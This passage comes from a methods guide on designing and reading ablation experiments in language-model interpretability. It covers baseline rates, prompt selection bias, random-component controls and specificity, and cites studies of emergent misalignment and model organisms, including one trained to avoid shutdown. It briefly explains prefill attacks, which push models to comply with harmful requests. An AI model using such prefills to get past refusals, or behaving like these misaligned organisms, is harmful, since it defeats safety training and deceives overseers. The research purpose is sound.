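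The choice of average matters too. For example, 12 of 200 prompts might trigger the behaviour with probability 0.9 and the other 188 with probability one in a million, so the expected number of prompts that trigger it is 10.8. An ablation that cuts the probability tenfold on only the 188 lowers the mean log-probability by 2.2 nats but leaves the expected count at 10.8. One that cuts it tenfold on only the 12 lowers the mean log-probability by just 0.14 nats, but the expected count falls to about 1. The mean log-probability therefore ranks the two ablations in the wrong order, which reporting the mean probability as well would reveal.

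Experiments on generated text have found the same gap. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained a small add-on to raise the correct answer's logit under teacher forcing, and saw no consistent change in the model's success rate on new questions, though its evaluations were small. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied models finding a fact in a long text. It identified heads that contributed strongly to the correct answer's logit while reading from parts of the text without the fact, but ablating them left the quality of the generated answers near the baseline. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that changes deeper inside the model can also fail to reach the output.

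Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures for exploring, when the aim is to give each component partial credit, and accept yes-or-no measures for confirming a result. This approach suits weak behaviours well. A researcher can rank the 32 layers by logit difference, then use a large set of prompts to count how often the behaviour occurs with only the top few layers ablated. Confirming three layers also requires correcting for only three tests instead of 32. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy and a probability difference side by side for each ablation, so the reader can check whether they agree.

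### Selecting prompts, and the trap in it

The second remedy is to make the behaviour occur more often. Detecting a halving takes about 750 prompts per arm at a 6% baseline, but only 40 at a 60% baseline, and the result concerns what the model does. The simplest method is to screen many prompts on the intact model and keep the ones that trigger the behaviour.

Even with deterministic decoding, random flips would then look like the behaviour disappearing, and the error is far larger when the model samples its answers at random. Suppose a researcher screens 1,000 prompts, each of which triggers the behaviour 6% of the time. About 60 will trigger it in the screening run. Their rate in that run is 100% only because the researcher selected them for triggering it, and they are no different from the other 940. On any rerun, about four of the 60 would be expected to trigger it.

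If the researcher uses the screening run as the baseline and ablates a layer for the rerun, the count falls from 60 to about four. The sign test gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁷, even though the ablation may have done nothing. This is regression to the mean, and it would happen for each of the 32 layers.

Real prompts differ from one another, which makes the trap less severe and harder to notice. If prompt i triggers the behaviour with probability pᵢ, the expected rate among the selected prompts on a rerun is:

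rerun rate = (sum of pᵢ²) / (sum of pᵢ)

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts trigger the behaviour 90% of the time and the other 950 do so about 1.6% of the time. The overall rate is again 6%, and about 60 prompts trigger the behaviour, but most of these now do so reliably, so the rerun rate is 68%. An ablation that has no effect would therefore seem to reduce the behaviour by about a third, a moderate effect that a researcher might believe.

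The researcher can correct for this by rerunning the intact model on the chosen prompts with new random samples, using that run as the baseline, and dropping the screening run from the analysis. Any prompts chosen by luck then affect the intact and ablated runs equally. The rerun also shows whether the screening worked. The gain is real if the new baseline is 68%, but if it returns to 6%, no prompt was better than the rest.

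Screening each prompt several times makes it easier to find the reliable ones, but the rerun is still necessary. Among 1,000 prompts that all trigger the behaviour 6% of the time, about 19 would trigger it at least three times in ten runs by chance.

Selecting prompts that reliably trigger a behaviour narrows the claim, even with a fair baseline. Those prompts may share some feature that the rest lack, and the components that the ablation finds may respond to that feature. A commenter on the post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* raises a similar complaint about emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated questions. The commenter argues that the most striking rates in the original work depended on hand-picked questions or on making the test look more like the training data. On the less selected questions,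 one model showed a rate of only 4–5%.

### Stronger prompts and prefilled answers

Changing the prompt can raise the baseline much further than choosing among existing prompts. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added a cue naming a wrong option to 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than they did without the cue. With an effect that large, a few dozen prompts would be enough to detect a halving. The same questions without the cue can also supply the activations for resample ablation.

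The study then ran its tests of mechanism only on questions where the cue had changed the answer and the model's explanation did not mention the cue. This was a second round of selection. Each model answered each question only once, so a fresh run would help show how many of the changes repeat.

Whether a cue distorts the mechanism depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. Anchoring and sycophancy are by definition responses to something in the prompt, so a stronger anchor or a more insistent user produces more of the same behaviour. But a model told to deceive has to read and follow an instruction, and a sweep on such prompts may find the layers that process the instruction. Those layers might play no part in the 3% of cases where the model deceives spontaneously.

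A researcher can test for this by combining the two remedies. They can use the strong prompts to find the layers, ablate those layers on the original prompts, and see whether a graded score for the behaviour falls. A fall would suggest that the two kinds of prompt share at least part of a mechanism.

Prefilling goes a step further by writing the start of the model's answer. If the answer to a harmful request already begins "Yes, absolutely", the model often carries on in the same spirit. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) wrote 23 such openings for each harmful request in its dataset and measured their effect as:

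prefill attack rate = rate of compliance with the opening − rate of compliance without it

If a model complies with 5% of requests unaided and 65% with the prefilled opening, the prefill attack rate is 60 percentage points. An ablation experiment on the prefilled prompts would start from the 65% baseline, and comparing that with the 5% shows how far the experiment has moved from the behaviour the researcher set out to explain.

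*Spilling the Beans* (2025), which tried to make models reveal hidden objectives, distinguishes two versions of prefilling. A prefilled response forces the start of the current answer, while a prefilled turn inserts text into the model's earlier answers and then lets it reply freely. The study treats prefilled turns as the weaker method, and used them on OpenAI's models because their interface did not allow prefilled responses.

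For ablation, prefilling an earlier turn may be better than prefilling the start of the answer, even though it is the weaker method. The first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. If the researcher has written those words, ablating the components that normally choose them may have no effect. The sweep will instead find the components that keep an answer consistent with its opening. When only an earlier turn is prefilled, the model still produces the first words of the new answer, although it may be imitating the prefilled turn.

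### Models trained to show the behaviour

The most thorough way to strengthen a behaviour is to fine-tune a model until it shows the behaviour. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists breed for experiments.

Fine-tuning does not always give a strong baseline. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reported no misaligned answers in the original model. After training on insecure code, the rate was 1.75% to 5.25%, depending on the training run and its length, and training on a dataset labelled "educational" gave 4.5% to 7.25%. The intervals were wide, and for one run at 4.25% the interval went from 0.25% to 11.75%. Detecting a halving from 4.25% takes about 1,070 prompts per arm, so an ablation study on that model would still have a weak baseline. Soligo et al., in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*,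 introduced datasets that produce misalignment more consistently and with fewer incoherent answers.

A rate of a few per cent is also weak evidence about its cause. *Position* fine-tuned models on data with no harmful intent and still found 54 misaligned answers (5.9% of the coherent ones) with one dataset and 47 (4.5%) with another, a dataset of scatological preferences. Earlier work had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. The paper notes that such rates alone are not enough to distinguish a misaligned persona from weakened safety training or a general loss of ability.

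*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, provides direct evidence that similar behaviour can have different internal causes. It identified a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o that drives misalignment after training on synthetic wrong answers. Some models trained on data written by humans also gave misaligned answers, often incoherent ones, but the feature was not very active in them. The researchers concluded that the misalignment in these models was probably a different effect. Ablating a feature found in one kind of model might well have no effect on the behaviour in the other.

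Other evidence points towards a shared mechanism. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* extracted a direction in activation space from one misaligned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ablating it also reduced misalignment in versions trained on other datasets and with larger sets of trainable weights. But a version trained with the smallest possible add-on learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the first, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The two directions still showed signs of having similar effects further downstream. On balance, results seem to carry over between models trained in similar ways, but the case that they carry over to a model nobody trained to misbehave is much weaker.

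The training recipe affects how easily a behaviour can be detected inside a model, even when the behaviour rate is the same. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that each showed a planted quirk 71% of the time. A logit lens, which translates a model's internal state into words at each layer, turned up words related to the quirk more often in the model that still chatted normally than in the one that repeated itself. Across 19 models with planted quirks, the lens's success rose with the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

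The pattern was less consistent in the clinical models that Wang, Bau and Wallace themselves trained to show biases about patients' gender, age or race. The researchers' tools detected more of the bias in race-bias models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less of it in gender-bias models that had kept more chat quality. These are correlations, and the tools read the models' internal states without ablating anything. The results still give good reason to distrust a localisation that comes from a single fine-tuned model.

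To limit the damage from fine-tuning, the researchers also averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In one age-bias model, biased answers stayed as common as before, at about 75%, when the fine-tuned weights made up 80% of the average. At 60% or less, the rate fell below the study's threshold. As the weights moved back towards the original, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's level. The researchers also recommend testing each model on matched prompts without the trigger, because a model that gives the biased answer with or without the trigger has learned a simpler behaviour than the intended bias.

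Fine-tuning can either amplify a tendency that the model already had or install a new one, and only the first helps to explain the original behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests a way to tell them apart. It trained a small fraction of the parameters in two groups of models on 450 blatant examples of a hidden behaviour. One group already showed the behaviour, but only in narrow circumstances, and the control group did not have it. When the training changed 5% of the parameters, the models that already had the behaviour showed it more strongly afterwards than their controls did. This held for all five behaviours tested, which included sycophancy and avoiding shutdown. If a model under study picks up a behaviour no faster than a comparable control, its fine-tuned version is probably a poor guide to the original weak behaviour.

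### The reverse test

A researcher can also run the reverse experiment, the sufficiency test, which inserts activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, instead of strengthening the behaviour and then removing it. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains interpretability methods to non-experts, uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the target. If inserting one activation from the source run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

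The reverse test suits weak behaviours because a low rate can rise much further than it can fall. Detecting the complete removal of a 6% behaviour takes about 120 prompts per arm, whereas detecting an insertion that raises the rate from 6% to 36% takes about 25. The researcher also needs only a few source runs in which the behaviour occurred, so 12 occurrences in 200 prompts may be plenty.

Raw increases are hard to compare when behaviours start from different rates. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures changes due to fine-tuning, divides each increase by the headroom above the base rate. The same scale works for insertions. If the highest possible rate is 100%, a rise from 6% to 53% is half of the headroom. The benchmark also reports the raw differences, so that readers can check how the division affects the results.

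The source run, which shows the behaviour, and the target run, which does not, need prompts that differ in whatever makes the behaviour likely. If both runs are instead sampled from the same prompt, their activations are identical until their answers first differ, because a transformer processes the prompt before it samples any of the answer. Inserting activations from the prompt would then change nothing, and inserting them from later in the answer may only pass on words that the model has already chosen. When a behaviour seems to occur at random, however, researchers may not know what makes it likely and so how the two prompts should differ.

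The reverse test measures sufficiency, not necessity, so it doesn't show whether the model normally relies on the component. It also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Both are necessary, but only inserting the neuron's output restores the completion, because an inserted activation carries the results of everything computed before it. Inserting the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the position of the answer, always reproduces the source's answer, so it can't show where the model computed that answer.

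In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out a related weakness of inserting a whole circuit, which is that the inserted signal can travel onwards through connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit blocks those routes, but that test has to start from a prompt on which the model already shows the behaviour.

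Logit difference, the best measure for most purposes, can mislead here. Suppose the model gives the target behaviour's token a log-probability of −6 and its usual answer −0.1, a difference of −5.9. An insertion that damages the model so badly that it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives both tokens −10.8. The logit difference rises to zero, which looks like a large step towards the behaviour, although the behaviour's token is now less than a hundredth as likely as before. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's log-probability separately.

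If no single layer has much effect, the researcher can insert the activations of several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda tried this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL with windows of three, five and ten layers, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend starting with single layers and treating a window's result as the joint effect of all its layers, since the larger effect may come from interactions between them.

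An insertion is most convincing when an ablation supports it. In *Convergent Linear Representations*, removing the direction from a misaligned model made it behave better, and adding it to the ordinary chat model made that model misbehave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, sets a stricter standard for strong evidence of a circuit. Restoring the activations should bring the behaviour back, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. A weak baseline mainly obstructs the ablation. With only the insertion, a researcher can say that a component can produce the behaviour, but not that the model uses it to do so.

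## Comparing the top-effect layers with random layers

A sweep ablates each layer in turn and ranks the layers by how much the behaviour weakens. Some layer always ranks first, even when no layer matters, and removing almost any part of a model does some damage. Before treating the top-effect layers as special, a researcher has to show that their effect repeats on new prompts and is larger than the effect of ablating randomly chosen layers.

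### Why the best layer of a sweep misleads

The 32-layer model from the earlier example shows a behaviour on 12 of 200 prompts. If the model samples its answers, so that each ablated run is an independent draw, and no layer affects the behaviour, each layer's count still varies around 12 by chance. A single layer has a 4.1% chance of a count of six or fewer, which would look as if ablating it had at least halved the behaviour. The chance that at least one of the 32 layers gets such a count is 1 − (1 − 0.041)³², or about 74%. The lowest count in the sweep is 5.6 on average.

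Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The winning layer owes its place to luck, so a rerun would be expected to give 12 again.

A weak baseline can also make the right layer hard to identify. Suppose one layer contributes to the behaviour, and ablating it halves the rate to 3%. Its count averages six, but any of the other 31 layers can get a count that low by chance. The contributing layer has the lowest count, with no ties, in only about 40% of sweeps. It is among the five lowest in roughly 80% of sweeps, so it is safer to test several layers further than to test only the lowest.

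Choosing the layers on one set of prompts and testing them on a held-out set corrects for the winner's curse. Huang split the copying prompts this way, and the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974. A graded score on a task the model does well can give a ranking this stable, but counts of a rare behaviour seldom do.

When the behaviour is rare, splitting the prompts leaves few occurrences for the test. Half of the 200 prompts would produce about six, so even removing all of them would only just be significant (p = 0.031). Better options are to write new prompts for the test, or to rank the layers with a graded score on a few prompts and save the rest for counting occurrences.

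The comparison with random layers still needs the held-out set. The top-effect layers were chosen because they had the lowest counts on the sweep prompts, so on those prompts they would have lower counts than random layers even if none of the 32 layers affected the behaviour.

A random split also leaves the two halves very similar. *Deneb-Vritra* used a harder test on Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. They ranked the heads on questions about company departments and topics, then tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. Heads that matter only for one kind of question would do well on a random split but fail this test.

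### What the random set has to match

A random control should match the candidate set in everything except which components it contains. Both sets need the same number of components, because ablating five layers usually does more damage than ablating one.

The type of component matters as well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks from five models. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of these components, so a random set of 70 would include about three. The 70 components ranked highest by one of their methods included an average of 17 to 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. A control that ignored type would have compared circuits containing many MLP blocks with sets made almost entirely of heads. Li and Subramani therefore matched their random sets to the circuits in both the number and type of components.

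An exact match in size is sometimes impossible. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the same method put about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks into the circuit, which left only about two for a control drawn from outside it. A layer sweep would have the same problem if the researcher chose 20 of the 32 layers as candidates, because only 12 would remain.

Depth matters because the earliest layers process the input for all the others, and damage there tends to spread to every task. With heads, the researcher can control for depth by drawing replacements from the same layer. Huang did this, excluding the candidates and never drawing the same head twice for one set. Three of Huang's five candidates were in layer 0, so if repeats had been allowed, one influential head there could have been drawn to replace all three.

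Each depth has only one layer, so the researcher has to use neighbouring layers as controls. If the candidate is layer 14 and the controls must lie within four layers of it, only eight layers qualify.

The size of the disturbance is the hardest property to match. Ablating two heads in the same layer may change the residual stream by very different amounts, because one head may add much more to it than the other. The researcher can measure that change and choose controls that produce a similar one. The comparison also protects against edits that are too weak to do anything. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on Laya's activations and picked out one direction, which *Deneb-Vritra* erased. The behaviour did not change, but the erasure was weaker than a random edit, so the result is poor evidence that the direction is irrelevant.

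### How many random draws

The researcher ablates the candidate set and *B* random sets on the held-out prompts, then counts the random sets that reduced the behaviour at least as much as the candidates did. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one to each number counts the candidate set as one of the possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). With five draws, this minimum is 0.17, so no result can be significant, however large the effect. The minimum is 0.09 with ten draws and exactly 0.05 with 19. With the eight neighbours of layer 14, it is 0.11.

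More draws also make the p-value more precise. If 5% of all possible random sets would match the candidates, 100 draws will typically include three to seven such sets, and 1,000 draws will typically include 43 to 57. One hundred draws are enough to recognise a clear result, but a borderline one needs closer to 1,000.

Drawing more random sets does not help if the pool contains a layer that all output depends on. Suppose there are three candidates, and ablating layer 0 reduces any output to gibberish. About one in ten random sets of three from the other 29 layers will include layer 0. If the behaviour needs coherent text, each of those sets removes it completely, so the p-value stays near 0.1 even if ablating the candidates also removes it completely. The researcher can prevent this by deciding beforehand to exclude any layer whose ablation ruins ordinary text from both the candidates and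 the random pool.

Each random draw needs a full set of runs if the researcher ablates its components together. With 1,500 prompts and 100 draws, the model has to produce 150,000 answers that someone then has to grade. Huang instead averaged single-head effects that were already measured, so 1,000 draws took no extra runs, but this comparison does not show what ablating all five heads together would do. For a rare behaviour, a sensible compromise is to compare many random sets on a graded score, which takes one forward pass per prompt, and to count occurrences of the behaviour for only a few of them.

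### How to read the outcomes

| Top-effect layers | Random layers | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the behaviour | Little or no reduction | The layers contribute more than comparable layers do on these prompts | Test whether other behaviours suffer as much |
| Reduce the behaviour | Reduce it about as much | General damage, or a behaviour spread over much of the model | Ablate fewer layers, or use a milder ablation |
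| No reduction, ample range | No reduction | These layers are not necessary on their own, within the minimum detectable effect | Look for other components that compensate |
| No reduction, baseline at the floor | No reduction | No conclusion | Raise the baseline or use a graded score |
| Reach zero | Reach zero | The test cannot rank the two sets | Ablate less, and check that the text is still coherent |
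| Reduce the behaviour | Results range from no effect to near-total loss | The random sets do not form a usable null | Draw more sets, match depth better, or exclude essential layers |

The two rows in which neither set reduces the behaviour can produce identical charts, and they can be distinguished only by the minimum detectable effect. If the experiment could have detected a fall from 60% to 45%, a flat line is evidence against a drop that large, but at a 1% baseline the same line would be compatible with almost any reduction.

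When ablating the top-effect layers and ablating random layers both bring the behaviour to zero, the likely cause is that the model is producing gibberish. Deception needs coherent sentences, so a model that can no longer write them scores 0% for deception. A researcher who ablated only the top-effect layers would see the behaviour vanish and might mistakenly conclude that they had found its source.

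### A clear difference in GPT-2

In Huang's held-out test, the candidate heads had a larger effect than random heads. The top five heads' average effect on log-probability was 0.412 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Random heads averaged 0.029 nats over 1,000 draws, and 90% of the draws fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Random heads from the same layers as the candidates did slightly more damage, averaging 0.051 nats. No draw from either control reached 0.412, so both p-values were 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws.

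Four of the five candidates were in the first two layers, where ablation might have done more damage whichever heads Huang chose. The layer-matched control rules this out as the main explanation. Its higher average of 0.051 is consistent with a small layer effect, but accounts for only about an eighth of the candidates' effect. The candidate heads again had a larger effect than both controls in a rerun with 500 prompts and in DistilGPT2.

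This case has a strong behaviour, a graded score, a stable ranking and 1,000 draws, conditions about as favourable as a researcher could hope for.

### When random sets do very different amounts of harm

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a separate study from *Phantom Gains*, ran the comparison on larger models. It covered four tasks on each of three models with about a billion active parameters. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu chose the candidate heads by their attention patterns rather than by an ablation sweep, then mean-ablated them as a group and compared the damage with that from ablating each of ten random sets of the same size from the same layers.

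The table shows some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Name movers copy the right name in the indirect-object task, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one. In the successor task, the model has to give the next item in a series such as the days of the week. The last column is the gap between the candidates and the random average, divided by the standard deviation of the random sets.

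| Model and task | Candidate heads | Ten random sets (mean ± SD) | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, greater-than | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | no spread |
| OLMoE, name movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, S-inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 2.7 |
| OLMo, successor | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.3 |
| OLMo, name movers | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Pythia, successor | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 0.6 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating random heads made no difference to Pythia on this task, so the 69-point loss from ablating the candidate heads is clearly due to those heads.

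Ablating the candidates lowered Pythia's score on the successor task by 38 points, but the effects of ablating random sets ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of 73. At least one random set therefore did nearly twice as much damage as the candidates, and by the formula above, the p-value is at least 2/11, or 0.18. Xu had earlier drawn a single random set for this comparison, and ablating it lowered the score by only 3.4 points. Judged against that set alone, the candidates would have appeared to do 11 times as much damage as random heads.

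Xu traces the widest nulls to layer 0, where heads do essential processing of the input, so removing any five of them is destructive. All five of OLMo's successor candidates were in that layer. Ablating them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero, and ablating random heads from layer 0 cut it most of the way to zero. The candidates may well do more than the other heads, but accuracy could not fall any further to show it. Xu advises against treating random heads from the same layer as a tight null when the candidates are in the first layers. This limits the usual recommendation to match for depth, which works best in the middle of a model.

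Xu summarises each comparison as a ratio of the two effects, which, like other normalised scores, is unstable when the denominator is near zero. The ratio for OLMoE's name movers is 34 because the random average happened to be −0.5. With ten draws, the standard error of that average is about 1.6 points. If the true average were −3, the ratio would be six. The gap in standard deviations, or the list of random results, is harder to misread.

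The comparison also depends on the measure. When Xu ablated OLMoE's S-inhibition heads, accuracy on the indirect-object task rose by about half a point, while ablating random sets of heads lowered it by 10.6 points on average. However, ablating the S-inhibition heads also cut the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy missed this change because the right name still had the higher logit on nearly every prompt. A researcher who wants to use the fall in logit difference as evidence should measure it for the random sets too, since ablating random heads from the same layers might also reduce it.

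Ablation can also make a behaviour more common. In Pythia, removing the five heads that Xu picked for a task about who lives in which city raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. When the baseline is low, a sweep for layers that suppress a behaviour may therefore succeed where a sweep for layers that produce it cannot.

### A spread-out behaviour and five draws

*Deneb-Vritra* is closer to what researchers usually find when no small set of components is responsible. On the held-out questions, Laya followed the misplaced name 75.0% of the time. The table gives the rate after ablating the top-ranked heads and after ablating the same number of random heads, averaged over five random sets. The last two columns give the model's accuracy on questions with the names in their proper places, which was 90.3% before ablation.

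| Heads ablated | Name followed, top heads | Name followed, random heads | Accuracy, top heads | Accuracy, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

Ablating the top three heads reduced the shortcut no more than ablating random heads did. Ablating the top ten reduced it by 8.1 points, compared with 1.4 for random heads. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the difference is only about 11 answers out of 160, and five random draws cannot give a p-value below about 0.17.

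With 40 or 80 heads the gap is much too large to dismiss, though the formal limit of 0.17 still applies. But the model also gets worse at answering ordinary questions. At 80 heads its accuracy on them has fallen by more than half, so much of the drop in the shortcut may be general damage. The comparison with random heads shows that this damage comes from removing those particular heads rather than from the number removed, so the top-ranked heads evidently do a great deal besides reading names.

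The study got a clearer result from a different kind of ablation. Laya reads each option's score from a marker token placed in front of the option. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 19.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90.0%. As controls, the researchers blocked six other kinds of connection, also in windows of four layers, and none changed the shortcut rate by more than 5.9 points. These controls are not random, but they closely match the main ablation in depth and extent, and differ from it only in which kind of connection is blocked, which is what the hypothesis is about.

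### Harm to other behaviours

If ablating the candidates has a larger effect than ablating random components, the candidates matter more than most components. But they may matter more for every task, in which case the sweep has found components the model uses generally, not the source of one behaviour. To test specificity, a researcher ablates the candidates on a second task and compares the effect with that on the first.

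Huang used addition as the comparison task to test whether the effect was specific to copying. Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.139 nats more on copying than on addition. For random heads this difference averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that 7.8% of draws matched or exceeded the top heads' difference (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 prompts, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. A real difference of 0.139 nats should have become clearer with more data. Huang therefore claims that the effect on copying in GPT-2 is repeatable, but not that it is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

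Addition was also an awkward second task, because GPT-2 small always gets the sums wrong, and a loss on them is hard to compare with a loss on a task it nearly always gets right.

Rare behaviours make the comparison even harder. Suppose an ablation lowers the rate of a behaviour from 6% to zero and accuracy on a general quiz from 90% to 80%. Quiz accuracy fell by more percentage points, but only by a ninth of its original value, while the behaviour disappeared entirely. Proportional loss seems fairer, but it can make the ablation look more specific to the behaviour than it is, because a slight general disturbance may be enough to remove a fragile behaviour while hardly affecting a robust skill. The best comparison is a second behaviour that is about as rare as the first and makes similar demands on the model.

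Li and Subramani tested specificity most thoroughly. They took six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions, and extracted a circuit for each from 1,000 examples. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They then zero-ablated each circuit on 200 held-out examples and compared it with a matched random set:

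necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / intact accuracy

Necessity averaged 0.56 under one method of ranking components, so ablating the circuits did far more damage than ablating random sets. By the usual standard, these circuits would count as a success. Under the other method, necessity averaged only 0.11.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated. For the method with high necessity, this gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points. Ablating the circuit for indirect object identification reduced accuracy on addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit did. The gap for the other method was 5.4 points. Mean ablation gave similar results, at 1.6 and 6.9 points respectively.

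The circuits for different tasks were largely the same. Under the first method, two tasks' circuits shared on average 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The choice of method made more difference than the choice of task, since the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their components.

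Smaller units gave more specific circuits. For circuits of single MLP neurons, the specificity gap was 29.4 points under one method and 26.8 under the other. But these circuits changed from one example to the next, and the neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. The results are discouraging for layer sweeps because layers are coarser than heads or MLP blocks, so top-effect layers are likely to be less specific than the circuits in this study. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and the tasks all had short answers, so results might differ for larger models or longer behaviours.

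Li and Subramani also had trouble with weak baselines. They repeated the analysis on checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2-1B, and found necessity hard to interpret for most of that period because accuracy on four of the tasks stayed near chance. In the last stage of training, accuracy on a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects rose from 38% to 93–98%. Necessity was still hard to interpret, because the model has only 272 components and removing even a few at random did a lot of damage. At the 10% setting, removing random sets lowered accuracy as much as removing the circuit. At 30%, removing the circuit lowered accuracy to 28–30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but removing random sets also lowered it substantially, to 38–63%.

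Limited range may also explain why necessity was low for evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", even in the fully trained models, which was one of their puzzles. Gemma 2 2B Instruct got 57% of these right, and guessing between "true" and "false" would get 50%. Ablating a circuit that contained all of the model's logic, and nothing else, could therefore lower the score by only about seven points.

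### Tests of published circuits

Wang and colleagues (2022) reported how closely their indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 small, but they had no reference distribution to show how close a match chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used random circuits to provide one in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six circuits. Two were programs that other researchers had compiled into a transformer, so the correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models and covered indirect objects, the greater-than task, copying a repeated sequence (induction) and completing Python documentation.

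Three of the tests Shi and colleagues used were deliberately strict. The first requires that the circuit and the full model be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The second requires that, once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains be unrelated to the full model's score. The third requires that every connection in the circuit matter more than a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting them again.

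The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. In toy transformers, the induction circuit passed the last two tests and the documentation circuit passed only the last. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without making the circuit a worse match for the model.

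The more lenient tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them, enough to show a win rate significantly above 90%. By this standard the circuits were far from random. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

The ablation test was less conclusive, and its result depended on where the random circuits came from. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, including the circuit itself, some of the four were no longer clearly more damaging. Shi and colleagues suggest that cutting any essential connection may be enough to break the task, in which case a random set containing one would do as much harm as the whole circuit. The test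 is therefore easier to pass when the candidates are excluded from the pool, as they are in Huang's layer-matched control and in Li and Subramani's control.

For the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when activations were replaced with those from a similar prompt, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from an ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

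A circuit passes the first two of their strict tests if the test finds no difference or no relation, but the researchers did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. This matters for rare behaviours because, with few prompts and a noisy score, almost any set of components would pass.

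## What repeated and alternative ablations reveal

Even with a strong baseline and matched random controls, a researcher can misjudge where a behaviour comes from. Other components may compensate for an ablated one, making it seem unimportant. A different kind of ablation may pick out different components, and a second set elsewhere in the model may matter as much as the set found first.

### Self-repair

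After Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over their function, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. Self-repair did not fully restore a head's direct effect on the output, and its strength varied greatly from prompt to prompt. It sometimes added back more than the ablation had removed.

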